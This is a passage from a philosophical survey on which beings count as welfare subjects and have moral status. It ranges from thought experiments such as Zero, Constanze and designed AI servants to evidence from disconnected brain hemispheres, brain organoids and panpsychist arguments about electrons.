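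Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, separates the question of what makes a life better or worse from the question of what makes something a welfare subject in the first place. He tries to answer only the second. On his theory, being a welfare subject is the same as being conscious, or at least having the capacity for consciousness, so someone in a dreamless sleep still counts. He doubts that consciousness is good in itself for the one who has it, so he can agree that Grey gains nothing by seeing grey and still regard Grey as a welfare subject.

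Lee draws some of his evidence from the questions we can sensibly ask. It makes sense to ask whether a conscious being has a life worth living, or whether it is doing better than another, but it is strange to ask whether a houseplant has a life worth living, or whether you are doing better than McDonald's. Lee also suggests, though he calls this speculative, that consciousness and welfare both need a subject, because consciousness concerns how things feel for someone and welfare concerns how good things are for someone.

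These considerations make it plausible that only conscious beings are welfare subjects, but they give less support to the claim that all conscious beings are. The test case is a being Lee calls Zero, who only has neutral experiences of grey and has no capacity for desire, knowledge or anything else that might be good for him. Nothing could possibly be good or bad for Zero. Lee says that Zero may be impossible, because a creature whose mind can't produce pleasure might have had a different sort of mind, but he doesn't rely on this.

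Lee answers that Zero has a welfare level of zero, which is different from having no welfare level. He draws an analogy with electric charge, where a photon has a charge of zero but the number three isn't the kind of thing that can have a charge. Likewise, Zero's life seems worse than a life in paradise and better than a life in hell, which suggests that it has a place on the welfare scale, whereas a rock has no life to compare.

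He then adds three more beings to show that Zero isn't so unusual:

- Happy can only ever feel one particular pleasure. Happy's life can't go better or worse than it does, but Happy is clearly a welfare subject.
- Balanced can only ever have an experience in which pleasure and pain exactly cancel out. Balanced always has a welfare level of zero and is still a welfare subject.
- Unhappy is always in pain.

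We can imagine a row of beings from Happy to Unhappy, in which pleasure gradually fades to nothing and then pain gradually increases. Zero, in the middle, feels neither. Everyone else in the row is a welfare subject, so Lee sees no good reason to leave out Zero.

Happy and Balanced do show that a welfare subject need not be able to do better or worse, or have a positive or negative total. But Happy has something good in its life and Balanced has both good and bad, while Zero has neither. These cases don't settle whether that difference matters, because zero can mean different things on different scales. A temperature of zero degrees Celsius is still a temperature, but a sound that fades to nothing is no longer a sound. Lee thinks Zero still has a level of welfare, as in the temperature case, while Smithies could say it has none, as in the sound case.

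Whether Zeros count as welfare subjects would make a practical difference if we cared about average welfare. Suppose a world contains one being with a welfare level of 10. If we add a Zero and count it, the average falls to 5, although nobody is worse off. With 99 Zeros, it falls to 0.1. If Zeros aren't welfare subjects, the average remains 10. Total welfare is 10 in every case. Lee says that we should count Zeros. Someone who doubts that harmless, neutral experiences could make a world so much worse might reject his view, but they might instead reject averages as a way to compare worlds.

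Lee assumes that welfare subjects have moral status, because almost everyone agrees that welfare matters. This assumption is safe for beings we can help or hurt, but less safe for Zero. If moral status means that we should take a being's welfare into account, we can do so for Zero and find that nothing we do affects its welfare. Lee himself thinks we should decide what to say about Zero by finding the theory that works best in clearer cases.

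### Constanze and Peaks

Two months after Lee's paper, van der Deijl (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* from cases closer to ordinary life. He defends sentientism, using "sentience" to mean consciousness of any kind. He mainly asks why consciousness should have the importance sentientism gives it.

One possible answer is that consciousness is valuable to whoever has it. In a thought experiment that tests this, an illness leaves Constanze stuck in a state where the total value of her experiences is zero. She has no pleasure or other good experiences. If consciousness is itself good for her, something bad in her experience exactly cancels it out. Another person, Peaks, has wonderful and horrendous experiences that also add up to zero. On balance, neither person's consciousness is valuable to them, but it is very hard to believe that they have no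 moral status. If a treatment could give Constanze a normal emotional life, we would have a reason to give it to her for her own sake.

The cases are convincing, but they don't refute the view that consciousness is valuable. Someone with £100 in the bank and a £100 debt has no net wealth, but she does have £100. Similarly, Peaks has many good experiences, even though the bad ones outweigh them. If consciousness is good in itself, Constanze has something good too. Van der Deijl accepts that having one thing that is good for you is plausibly enough for moral status, so a defender of the view can say that both Peaks and Constanze have moral status.

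He considers the reply that, to matter morally, it is enough for a being to have had something good or bad in its life at some time. He answers by supposing that Constanze was born with her condition. But if consciousness is good in itself, she has had that good since birth, along with whatever cancels it. The earlier objections from the philosopher in Hell and the slight ache are stronger, because they cast doubt on whether consciousness is good in itself. If it isn't, Constanze may have nothing good or bad in her experience, and we need another explanation of why she matters.

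A second answer is that consciousness matters because it gives a being the capacity for welfare. Van der Deijl objects that capacities can be more or less remote. An oak tree can grow leaves now, but an acorn must first become a tree. If moral status requires an immediate capacity for good or bad experiences, Constanze has no moral status. If a remote capacity is enough, then a frozen human embryo has moral status, because it could develop into someone who feels things. He argues that the same applies to an AI system that isn't conscious now but might become so as technology advances. If these beings have moral status, consciousness isn't necessary for it.

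We could look for a capacity between these two, perhaps that of a being that still has the parts of the brain that produce good and bad experiences. Van der Deijl replies with the case of El, a patient who has to stay awake during surgery. Doctors could use a drug to switch off those parts of her brain, or they could remove them for the length of the operation and then put them back exactly as they were. El's experience would be the same either way, so it would be strange if she kept her moral status when doctors switched those parts off but lost it when they took them out.

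We could avoid these results by combining the two conditions, so that a being has moral status if it is conscious now and could come to have good or bad experiences, even if this would take surgery. Constanze and El would qualify, but the embryo and the unconscious AI system wouldn't. Combining the conditions is also fairly natural, because a conscious being already exists as someone who could benefit. This view would exclude Zero, since nothing could ever benefit him.

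Van der Deijl prefers the view that every conscious being has a level of welfare, so that being it is good, bad or neutral. He calls conscious beings with no welfare goods or bads Neutrals. He then imagines that we can use our resources either to install a module that makes an unconscious robot conscious and gives it a life with more good experiences than bad, or to give a Neutral a therapy that provides a similar life. He thinks we should choose the Neutral, because it would be unfair to pass over someone who already exists in order to create someone new, and the robot isn't conscious, so there is nobody yet for whose sake we could install the module.

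How unfair this seems depends on which Neutral we imagine. Constanze was well once, probably remembers it, and may want to recover. If we spent the money on the robot, we would be letting her down. A creature that has only ever seen blue remembers nothing and wants nothing. It would have hardly any psychological connection to the being that enjoyed life after the therapy, so on McMahan's account of time-relative interests, its present interest in the therapy would be very weak. It would then have little more claim to the money than the robot. If the same mind would continue, it does have a small claim, but the comparison supports nothing stronger in such a bare case. The therapy is impossible for Zero, so no choice we made could be unfair to him.

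## Do goals matter if none of them is about oneself?

Suppose a being feels pleasure and pain and can plan years ahead, but its only ultimate goal is for a certain forest to survive. It keeps itself alive only so that it can protect the forest, for example by putting out fires. If the forest thrives, is that good for the being? And if the being never felt anything, would its goal still give us a reason to treat it well?

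### Getting what one wants

According to the simplest desire theory of welfare, getting what we want is good in itself for us, and wanting something that doesn't happen is bad for us (Heathwood 2014, *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*). Stronger desires count for more. The guardian wants the forest to thrive, so on this theory its life goes better when the forest does.

The trouble with the simple theory is that people want so many things. Parfit imagined that you meet an ill stranger on a train and come to want the stranger to recover. If the stranger later recovers and you never hear of it, the theory implies that your life has gone better. Barrett adds that the problem remains even if you learn of the recovery. If you had kept hoping for years and then heard the good news, it would still be odd to say that the recovery itself had benefited you.

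Overvold (1980) raised a related problem in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*. If whatever people most want to do is best for them, nobody can sacrifice themselves. Even a woman who knowingly gives up her life for others, because she most wants to do that, has acted in her own interest. Overvold's solution is to count only desires and aversions about outcomes that couldn't obtain at a given time unless the person existed then. My desire to enjoy a meal counts, because I can't enjoy it without existing, but my desire for a stranger to recover doesn't, because that could happen without me. Parfit similarly suggested counting only desires about one's own life.

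Overvold's test counts too much as good for a person. David Velleman objected that I can't do my duty unless I exist, so if I want to do my duty, the test counts doing it as good for me even when it ruins me. The test also depends on how we describe a desire. Lewis would redescribe the guardian's wish as a wish to inhabit a world where the forest survives, which the guardian can't do without existing. Barrett avoids both problems by counting only what people want for their own sake rather than someone else's. He allows that some desires are for nobody's sake, or for the sake of the world, and the guardian's seems to be one of these.

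Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, argues for another restriction, on which satisfying a desire benefits someone only if the desire involves positive emotion, or a disposition to feel it. Someone who politely leaves the last slice of pizza does what she is motivated to do, but without enthusiasm, so we can still say that she gave something up. On this view, a guardian that delights in the thought of a thriving forest could benefit from one. But you might also feel warmth towards the stranger on the train, so this restriction doesn't solve Parfit's problem by itself.

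### Two desires and a fire

Suppose an ordinary forest ranger has a desire of strength 8 for the forest to survive and a desire of strength 5 to survive herself. A satisfied desire adds its strength to her welfare, and a frustrated one subtracts it. The restricted theory is Overvold's.

| What happens | Unrestricted theory | Restricted theory |
|---|---|---|
| Forest and ranger both survive | 8 + 5 = 13 | 5 |
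| Forest survives, ranger dies | 8 − 5 = 3 | −5 |
| Forest burns, ranger survives | −8 + 5 = −3 | 5 |
| Forest burns, ranger dies | −8 − 5 = −13 | −5 |

If the ranger can save the forest only by dying, the unrestricted theory implies that dying is better for her, because it gives her a score of 3 and living gives her −3. On the restricted theory, dying leaves her 10 worse off, so she is sacrificing herself.

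The guardian's only desire is about the forest. On the unrestricted theory, the guardian gains 8 if the forest survives and loses 8 if the forest burns. On the restricted theory, both figures are 0, so the guardian would not benefit even if it spent decades saving the forest and succeeded completely.

The guardian's pains could still be bad for it. Overvold counts aversions as well as desires, and the guardian's pain can't occur unless the guardian exists. If smoke burns its lungs and it is averse to the pain with a strength of 3, its life goes worse by 3, whatever happens to the forest. Grief over the burned trees would also count if the guardian is averse to the grief. In this thin sense, it has a goal about itself, as the sea animal may.

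Barrett's version is harder to apply. If the guardian has no idea of itself, it may be unable to want relief for its own sake rather than someone else's. Barrett could say that an aversion to pain is automatically for the sake of whoever is in pain, but then wanting something for one's own sake wouldn't always involve thinking of oneself.

### Servants who want to serve

Engineers might one day build beings whose goals all concern other people. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen defends designing intelligent robots that want to serve. In *Designing People to Serve*, he imagines the Person-o-Matic, a machine that can build a person from metal and plastic, or from synthetic DNA, with almost any likes and dislikes. He asks which kinds of people it would be permissible to make with it.

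*Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) summarises his argument that nothing is wrong with creating servants who enjoy their work and would still want to do it after careful reflection. They would be like an employee who likes washing dishes. Their happiness should satisfy a utilitarian, and their considered choice should satisfy someone who cares more about autonomy.

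How much these servants gain depends on what they want. If a robot wants the laundry to be clean, its goal is about the laundry, so on the restricted theory it doesn't benefit when the laundry is clean. If it wants to be the one who serves, its goal is about itself and passes Overvold's test, because it can't serve without existing. Barrett would still exclude this goal if the robot has it only for its master's sake. So the claim that serving is good for the servant rests mainly on the joy it feels, and a servant designed without that joy might not benefit at all from a lifetime of successful service.

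Schwitzgebel and Garza think that even joyful servants can be wrong to create. They describe a talking cow that offers itself as a meal to diners in a restaurant. The cow's mind is as sophisticated as the diners', so its life matters as much as theirs, but it would give up that life for their dinner. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that the cow lacks self-respect, and they blame its makers for this. Robo-Jeeves, a butler who would burn off his legs to make his owner smile, has the same fault. His desires also depend entirely on his owner's, so if the owner's preferences become irrational, his must too. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that any AI with the moral status of a human being should be able to appreciate its own value.

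Their Sun Probe is closer to the guardian, because it has no master. It is a conscious spacecraft that begins its existence by diving into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission and dies in ecstasy as it sends back its last results. They would say it lacked self-respect if it were dying to measure the temperature of a can of soda. But a human scientist might willingly die for important discoveries, so they look for the problem in the probe's history. They compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other ways of life and eventually chooses the same mission. They propose that an AI able to reflect on its values should have time to explore other values and perhaps change its mind.

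Neither proposal requires an AI to have goals about itself. Second Probe ends up with the same self-sacrificing desires as Sun Probe, and Schwitzgebel and Garza regard its choice as more autonomous. The guardian might likewise know that its life is worth as much as anyone's and still want only to protect the forest. But it would need some idea of itself to know what its life is worth, so designers couldn't give self-respect to a being without such an idea.

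In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) objects to willing servants even when nobody asks them to make trivial sacrifices. He assumes that they are happy, do nothing immoral, are free to leave, and have wanted to serve since they came into existence. He argues that their autonomy is still impaired, because everything they want depends on what somebody else wants. He compares them to the deferential wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, but unlike the servants, she has at least some desires of her own.

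Bales also objects to how the servants come to exist. Outside causes shape everyone's desires, but people who design a being's desires to suit themselves are treating it as a tool. The guardian avoids his first objection if it cares about the forest rather than somebody's wish to have one, but it avoids the second only if nobody made it to guard the forest. Bales says he would object even to creating an AI that wanted only to promote the good, because it would be a mere tool of morality.

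Petersen's side has two replies. The first is that people bred labradors to enjoy fetching, and few of us think that was wrong. Bales answers that labradors have plenty of desires unrelated to human wishes, and often want to go on fetching after their owners have had enough. The second is that a happy servant has lost nothing, since it wouldn't otherwise have existed. Bales compares this to a case from Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child in order to sell it into slavery. That seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life. The case shows that creating someone can be wrong without making them worse off. But a human slave, unlike a willing servant, will almost certainly come to want freedom, so the case gives less support to the claim that creating the servant is also seriously wrong.

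Even if Petersen is right, his defence may not apply to every AI. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses an AI called Emma, whose makers can't create her with a wholehearted desire to serve. They would have to shape her values later, which the Person-o-Matic never has to do.

### Phenumb's failures

Some philosophers think a creature can deserve sympathy for a thwarted goal even if the failure doesn't feel bad. In *Sympathy and subjectivity*, Carruthers argues that pain harms us only because we don't want it. He imagines a masochist who welcomes certain pains for their own sake, and cites patients on morphine who don't mind their pain. He concludes that the most basic psychological harm is a frustrated desire.

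Carruthers then adds that, to be harmed, the person must believe that the desire is frustrated. In his example, a woman commissions a statue of her late husband, then leaves Earth forever on a rocket without a radio. Months later, lightning destroys the statue. It mattered greatly to her, but Carruthers thinks its destruction doesn't harm her, because she will never know. He says the statue's survival is good from her perspective, but distinguishes this from what is good for her.

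Carruthers imagines a character called Phenumb to test whether the harm lies in the belief or in how it feels. Phenumb is conscious and can feel pain, but he feels no satisfaction when he succeeds and no disappointment when he fails. He can still say which projects matter most to him, and when one fails, he can say that something valuable has been lost. Carruthers thinks we should sympathise with him after a failure, and feel some impulse to help if he asks, because he has failed to get what he wanted.

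Phenumb's goals don't have to be about himself. If the woman on the rocket did learn about the lightning, Carruthers would count that as a harm to her, though her desire was about a statue. So he would also say that the guardian is harmed when it learns that the forest has burned, while Overvold's theory implies that it isn't. Parfit's stranger is a problem for Carruthers, because if you learn that the stranger has died and feel nothing, it is hard to see how the news has harmed you.

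Perhaps we sympathise with Phenumb because he has been struggling towards something. A person can spend years on a project, and its failure seems to make her life go worse in a way that the stranger's death doesn't. But this explanation fits best if she also wants her own efforts to succeed. The guardian would be just as satisfied if rain put out the fire, and it wouldn't mind learning that its own work had made no difference.

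Carruthers also argues that the frustrated desire doesn't have to be conscious. All that is needed is an active desire for something and an active belief that it hasn't happened. Unlike an animal with no conscious states, Phenumb knows what he wants and has preferences about his own desires, but neither difference seems to matter. If Mary craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't, we can sympathise with her craving, although she has no further desire to satisfy it. In *Suffering without Subjectivity* (2004), Carruthers argues that even suffering can occur without phenomenal consciousness.

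However, he lists only those two differences because he thinks that mental states are conscious when their owner can have thoughts about them. Someone who rejects that theory will see a third difference, since Phenumb has experiences and the animal has none. Phenumb is good evidence that we can sympathise with someone who doesn't feel disappointed, but much weaker evidence that we can sympathise with a being that feels nothing. Carruthers also claims only that sympathy for unconscious frustration would be appropriate, and leaves open whether morality requires it.

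### Respect without welfare

Mogensen thinks we could wrong a being even if we could neither harm nor benefit it. He imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, is fairly reliable at judging what is worth doing, understands her options, and didn't get her values through manipulation. Because she has no feelings, Mogensen argues, nothing is good or bad for her. But she governs her own life, and he thinks others should respect that.

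Mogensen begins with a duty we already recognise, to respect people's choices. This isn't just concern for their welfare, because it can be wrong to interfere in someone's life even when we know that it would benefit them. He argues that a choice can deserve this respect without being about the chooser's own good. For example, it would be wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew for the sake of her health, even if she avoids meat purely for moral reasons. So even if autonomous choices depend partly on a person's beliefs about the good life, as Jonathan Pugh suggests, it doesn't follow that we have to respect only choices about what is good for the chooser. That restriction would exclude Artemis.

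Mogensen also argues from the wrongness of killing. It seems no less wrong to kill a person against her will if she is old or unhappy and has less to lose. If this is because killing overrides her authority over her own life, it would be wrong to kill Artemis too. He thinks it would clearly be wrong to kill any number of beings like Artemis to give a hamster a huckleberry.

This is the best argument for giving moral status to a being with purely selfless goals, because it doesn't require success to be good for the being. It protects the guardian only if the guardian can reflect on its goal and judge it worth pursuing. Even then, the protection has limits. Suppose we could save the forest more effectively by locking the guardian up. If the guardian agreed because it cared only about the forest, we would have its consent. If it refused, we would have to justify overruling it, even if its reasons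 had nothing to do with its own freedom.

Respect also gives the guardian a weaker claim to our help. Mogensen points out that someone who needs money for medicine has a claim on us that someone who wants money for their church doesn't, even if the church matters more to them. Similarly, we shouldn't hinder the guardian without good reason, but we wouldn't owe it help with the forest the way we would owe help to someone in pain.

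Artemis's history makes designed servants a difficult case. If their makers gave them values they can't give up, they fail one of the conditions Mogensen uses to describe Artemis. It would be perverse if makers could deprive a being of protection by controlling it more thoroughly. But Mogensen offers these conditions only as sufficient for autonomy, so the servants might still be autonomous in some other way.

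He is less certain whether Artemis must be conscious. If an unconscious being could be autonomous, ignoring its autonomy might be a kind of prejudice. But perhaps an autonomous agent needs justified beliefs about the world, and those may require conscious perception. People with blindsight can often guess correctly about objects they don't consciously see, but they don't seem justified in believing the objects are there.

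Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, draw a firmer conclusion from John Rawls's political philosophy. Rawls held that people count as full members of society if they have the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires sentience, so an AI could be a person without being able to feel, though they don't think any current system is one. A conception of the good could presumably centre on a forest, but the guardian doesn't need a sense of justice for its work.

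### Agents that feel nothing

In *Agential value*, Delon argues that agency is enough for both welfare and moral status, even without sentience. His view is similar in spirit to Feinberg's, which based interests on wants of many kinds. Delon thinks some things are good for an agent because they promote its aims, and others, such as planning and exploring, because they exercise its agency. Neither source of value requires aims about oneself. The first faces the problem of Parfit's stranger, since it isn't clear why fulfilling an aim that has nothing to do with an agent's life should make that life better. The second avoids this problem, because the guardian's planning is part of its own life, even though the plans are about trees.

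Kagan's account of agency is narrower. According to Mogensen, Kagan's agents have preferences about themselves that guide what they do, so a guardian with no such preferences wouldn't qualify. Kagan imagines a scientist who captures a small robot on a planet of unconscious robots and is about to cut it open when the robot's mother arrives and begs for its life. Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong to continue. Mogensen agrees, but thinks we are responding to the robots' emotions. Corporations also seem to have preferences about themselves, and we don't feel this way about breaking one up. The mother is also pleading for her child and not for herself, so in her case we aren't moved by a goal about herself.

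Whether emotions can occur without consciousness is controversial. In one series of experiments that Mogensen describes, researchers showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces didn't change how people said they felt, but they changed how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty people poured and drank. Mogensen takes this as some evidence for unconscious emotion, though he admits that such weak reactions hardly seem to affect anyone's welfare.

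Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some artificial agents may already have welfare without being conscious. Their argument relies on Simple Connection, the principle that a being is a welfare subject if and only if it can have at least one of the things that make a life go well. So if knowledge or satisfied desire is one of those things, an unconscious agent that can have it is a welfare subject. The principle leaves open which desires count. If only desires about oneself do, an unconscious guardian would need some other good, such as knowledge, to qualify.

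They defend the principle by imagining a zombie whose desires are satisfied. If this doesn't benefit the zombie, they ask, why would it do so once the zombie had a single unchanging experience of a white visual field, or a constant mild pleasure? They also point out that people's desires can be satisfied during dreamless sleep, which seems to make their lives go better. One could reply that sleepers still have the capacity for consciousness, but then a being with that capacity could be a welfare subject even if it never had an experience.

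Veit replies in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that Simple Connection needs an argument. Health may be good for us, and a plant can be healthy, but it doesn't follow that plants have welfare. He agrees that the white field makes no difference, because it doesn't feel good or bad. In his view, the mild pleasure does create a welfare subject, but the pleasure has no connection to the zombie's desires, so satisfying those desires still doesn't benefit the zombie. He also accepts the consequence about beings that never wake up. If scientists duplicated a human being, froze the duplicate and destroyed it five years later, he would call the duplicate a welfare subject with a welfare level of zero.

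Veit's reply about the mild pleasure is convincing, but his example of the frozen human is less convincing. Many people would find it strange to say that someone who never had an experience had a welfare level, and the duplicate may seem to matter only because we imagine it waking up.

Veit doesn't require goals about oneself either. In his version of the case, an AI wants to help people and feels satisfaction when it succeeds, and he thinks its life then goes better. But this could be because its desire is satisfied or because it feels good. To separate these explanations, suppose the guardian's forest has burned down, but someone tells the guardian that the forest is safe, and it is delighted. On the restricted theory, the delight can be good for the guardian, and the loss of the forest doesn't make its life go worse.

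## Which real beings might feel without a self or goals?

Nobody has established that any real being feels pleasure or pain without a sense of self or goals. Some candidates almost certainly have no self but may not feel anything. Others may well have feelings but probably have more of a self than the sea animal.

### Simple animals and early foetuses

A nematode, a tiny worm with about 300 nerve cells, backs away from things that could harm it. It may be in pain, or this may be only a reflex. Roelofs and Kuske (2024), in *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?*, write that even if a simple organism is conscious, such a response doesn't show whether it is escaping distress or pursuing pleasure. They think we have more evidence when an animal has several drives and trades them off. If a hungry animal puts up with a mild electric shock to reach food but gives up when the shock gets stronger, it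 seems to treat the shock as bad.

But such an animal also wants food, and the sea animal wants nothing except, perhaps, for its pain to stop. Other evidence of feeling raises the same problem. One theory links consciousness to flexible learning, which vertebrates, insects and octopuses seem capable of, but jellyfish and nematodes don't. An animal that learns to avoid whatever hurt it must retain something from one moment to the next. Roelofs and Kuske also point out that a brain helps an animal distinguish its own body from the world around it, which is already a rudimentary self. So the animals most likely to feel are the least like the sea animal. A jellyfish might feel pain without having a self or goals, but we would have very little reason to believe that it does.

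A human foetus is a more promising candidate, because it normally develops into someone who feels. If McMahan is right that a newly conscious foetus may be an unconnected individual for a while, it would have no plans and presumably no idea of itself. But nobody knows when a foetus becomes conscious or whether its first experiences feel good or bad. It moves long before birth, but its early movements may be reflexes. By the time it feels anything, it may also feel its own body, which Metzinger might count as having a self.

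### Half a brain on its own

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the connections between the damaged half of the brain and the rest of the nervous system. This operation, a hemispherotomy, leaves the disconnected half in the skull with its blood supply intact. That half gets no information from the senses, except sometimes smell, and can't move any part of the body. The other half clearly supports consciousness, because patients can say how they feel, but nobody can ask the disconnected half whether it feels anything.

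Bayne, Seth and Massimini, in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, suggest that it might be conscious too. By an "island of awareness" they mean a stream of consciousness that no sensory input shapes and no movement can express. Dreamers are not islands, because they can wake up and describe their dreams. Another possible island is a whole brain outside the body. In one experiment, researchers removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and restored circulation and some cell function. They saw no brain-wide activity, but the solution they used may have suppressed it.

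Brain scans gave the idea some early support. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, scanned two young patients and found that activity in the disconnected half still formed the usual networks. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, studied the default mode network, which is active when people think about themselves. They scanned 26 patients and 24 healthy people, but only eight patients had a disconnected half intact enough to analyse. In those eight, activity in parts of the network still rose and fell together, much as in healthy people. In healthy people, activity in certain other regions tends to fall when activity in the network rises, and this opposition was weaker in the disconnected halves. Two patients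 had also been scanned before surgery, and their single network had split into two separate ones afterwards.

Electrical recordings suggest a different conclusion. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, studied ten children, seven of whom had lost the connections to an entire hemisphere and three to a large part of one. They compared recordings from scalp electrodes made up to a year before surgery with others made between seven months and three years after it. The children were awake each time. The researchers used two measures:

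- **Slow-wave power**, the strength of waves that repeat fewer than two times a second. After surgery it rose in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. It also rose on the other side in nine of them, but the average change there was not statistically significant.
- **The spectral exponent**, which describes how steeply the strength of the signal falls from slow frequencies to fast ones. The fall is steeper in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in the vegetative state. After surgery it became steeper in the disconnected cortex of all ten children, but on the other side in only five.

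Colombo and colleagues then compared each side's spectral exponent with values from 44 healthy children who were awake or napping. The connected side matched children who were awake, and the disconnected side matched children in deep sleep. In nine of the ten patients, the value for the disconnected side was outside the range for children who were awake. The researchers conclude that awareness in the disconnected side is probably absent or reduced.

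This evidence is good but not conclusive. People in this kind of sleep are sometimes conscious. When researchers woke them repeatedly during the night, they described dreams 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the study. People with a rare genetic condition called Angelman syndrome have strong slow waves while conscious. Scalp electrodes can also miss small regions that are behaving differently. And the disconnected cortex differed from a cortex in normal deep sleep. Its waves were weaker and longer, and it lacked spindles, short bursts of activity that depend on the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain.

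The scans are weaker evidence. Bauer and colleagues regard the default mode network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Even its necessity is doubtful because, as Colombo and colleagues point out, psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network in people who are having vivid experiences. The network can also persist in people under general anaesthesia.

A better test might be to stimulate the disconnected cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex its electrical response is. The response is usually complex in conscious people. But Cecconi, Laureys and Annen note in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* that researchers validated such measures against other signs of consciousness in people and animals. A disconnected hemisphere gives no other signs, so a high score might show only that its activity is complex.

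If the disconnected half has experiences, it may also have a self, since it developed as part of a child's brain. In Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?*, Theodor Rüber, who worked on the 2026 scans, says he imagines that any experience there would be like dreaming. Dreamers usually feel that they are someone, and they often want things. If we take the survival of the default mode network as a sign of consciousness, we should probably also take it as a sign of some sense of self. Neither the scans nor the electrical recordings show whether anything feels good or bad.

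### Brain tissue grown in a laboratory

Neural organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. Bayne and colleagues describe organoids with mature nerve cells that fire and produce waves somewhat like those of a premature baby's brain. When they wrote in 2020, organoids had no blood vessels and no clear front or back.

An organoid has never had a body or senses, so there is little reason to think it has a sense of self or wants anything. If one were in pain, it would be much like the sea animal. But there is no good evidence that any organoid feels anything. According to Scientific American, most scientists think that organoids aren't close to consciousness. Experiments on isolated pieces of cortex also suggest that activity depends on size. A piece measuring 10 by 6 millimetres was active only once every 10 to 30 seconds, while pieces of 30 by 20 millimetres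 developed a sleep-like rhythm of about one wave a second. An organoid isn't a piece of adult cortex, but these results give us no reason to expect a small, isolated network to be awake.

Larger organoids may be harder to judge. In Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth points out that an organoid might be conscious according to one person's favourite theory but not another's. Even a conscious organoid might have only neutral experiences, like the brain tissue Shepherd imagines.

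### Could an electron suffer?

Panpsychists believe that consciousness is a fundamental feature of the physical world and exists throughout it. Gottlieb and Fischer discuss a version that begins with a point about physics. Physicists can tell us what mass and charge do, but not what they are in themselves. On this view, what they are in themselves is a very simple kind of experience, and human consciousness consists of many such experiences combined. The argument that electrons have moral standing then goes as follows:

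1. If this view is true, electrons are conscious.
2. If consciousness is enough to make something a welfare subject, electrons are welfare subjects.
3. If a welfare subject must also be able to feel good or bad, electrons probably qualify anyway. Panpsychists want to explain human experience without leaving any gaps, and it is hard to see how the agony of a broken leg could come from experiences that had no good or bad feeling in them at all.
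4. All welfare subjects have moral standing, so electrons plausibly have it.

Gottlieb and Fischer also argue that we can't easily dismiss electrons as trivial. An electron's experiences may be extremely faint, but they might continue without a break for as long as the universe exists. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or more than 170 million human lifetimes of 80 years. Even if an electron's experiences were a hundred million times weaker than ours, an electron that old would already have had more than one human lifetime's worth. This assumes we can multiply intensity by duration, which seemed the best measure for the sea animal. But nobody has any idea how intense an electron's experiences would be, so the total could still be tiny.

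Yet they conclude that none of this gives us a reason to change what we do. We can affect electrons. For example, when an electron collides with a positron, its antiparticle, both disappear and leave two photons. This might count as the electron's death, but we don't know whether it would prevent a good future or a bad one. We can't learn much from an electron's behaviour either. Electrons repel one another. If eels did the same, their biology would give us reason to think they disliked being close together, but we have no such reason to think this of electrons.

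Someone might reply that there are so many electrons that we should spend a great deal on finding out what is good for them. Gottlieb and Fischer answer that nobody knows how to begin, and that the chance of success is too small to create a duty to try. They compare electrons to sentient aliens too far away for us ever to affect. This is a good answer, but it shows only that we can't help electrons, not that their suffering would be unimportant.

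Roelofs and Kuske question the third step. Good and bad feelings might come from a particular arrangement of neutral experiences, much as a tune can be sad though none of its notes is. They also point out that an electron that moves away from another might be escaping the pain of being close or enjoying the pleasure of being further away, and its behaviour fits both equally well. Unless we already have a strong argument that electrons must have feelings, it seems more reasonable to take this as some evidence that they feel neither than to conclude that they feel one or the other and we can't tell which. Their behaviour is too simple to show the pattern of either.

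The practical consequences of panpsychism depend on which things are conscious as wholes and which kind of consciousness matters. If every object is conscious and any consciousness is enough, then even a vase has moral status, though it is hard to say what would be bad for a vase. If only good and bad feelings matter and only animals with brains have them, panpsychism may change very little. Roelofs and Kuske expect something in between, with a typical panpsychist confident that insects have moral status but unsure about plants.

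If plants did feel anything, they would be good candidates for feeling without a self. A gardener can graft a branch from one tree onto another, and as far as anyone can tell, the leaves don't register any difference. Electrons are a less clear case because, as Gottlieb and Fischer note, some philosophers think all consciousness includes self-consciousness, so a conscious electron might have it too. But this would be something like Zahavi's for-me-ness, which doesn't require any idea of being someone.

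### Other subjects inside a human body

Some philosophers have suggested that each of us may contain other conscious beings. Crummett (2022), in *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?*, calls them "non-agential subjects". Such a subject exists inside an organism and has experiences that matter morally, but it isn't responsible for at least some of what the organism voluntarily does. Crummett argues only that ordinary adults might well contain such subjects. One possible example is the right hemisphere, if it has its own consciousness and the left hemisphere controls it.

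Coleman (2025), in *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, worries about how these subjects' lives go. He presents a letter from "Vincent", who says he is Coleman's visual cortex. Vincent sees whatever Coleman looks at and has to process it, even during dreams. He isn't in pain, but he is frustrated and thinks he is effectively a slave, because he exists only to serve somebody else. Coleman isn't sure how seriously to take the letter, and admits he might have made it up. But he argues that panpsychists can't easily deny that there are subjects like Vincent. The human visual cortex has four to six billion nerve cells, so it would look arbitrary to say that complex brains are conscious but complex parts of brains are not.

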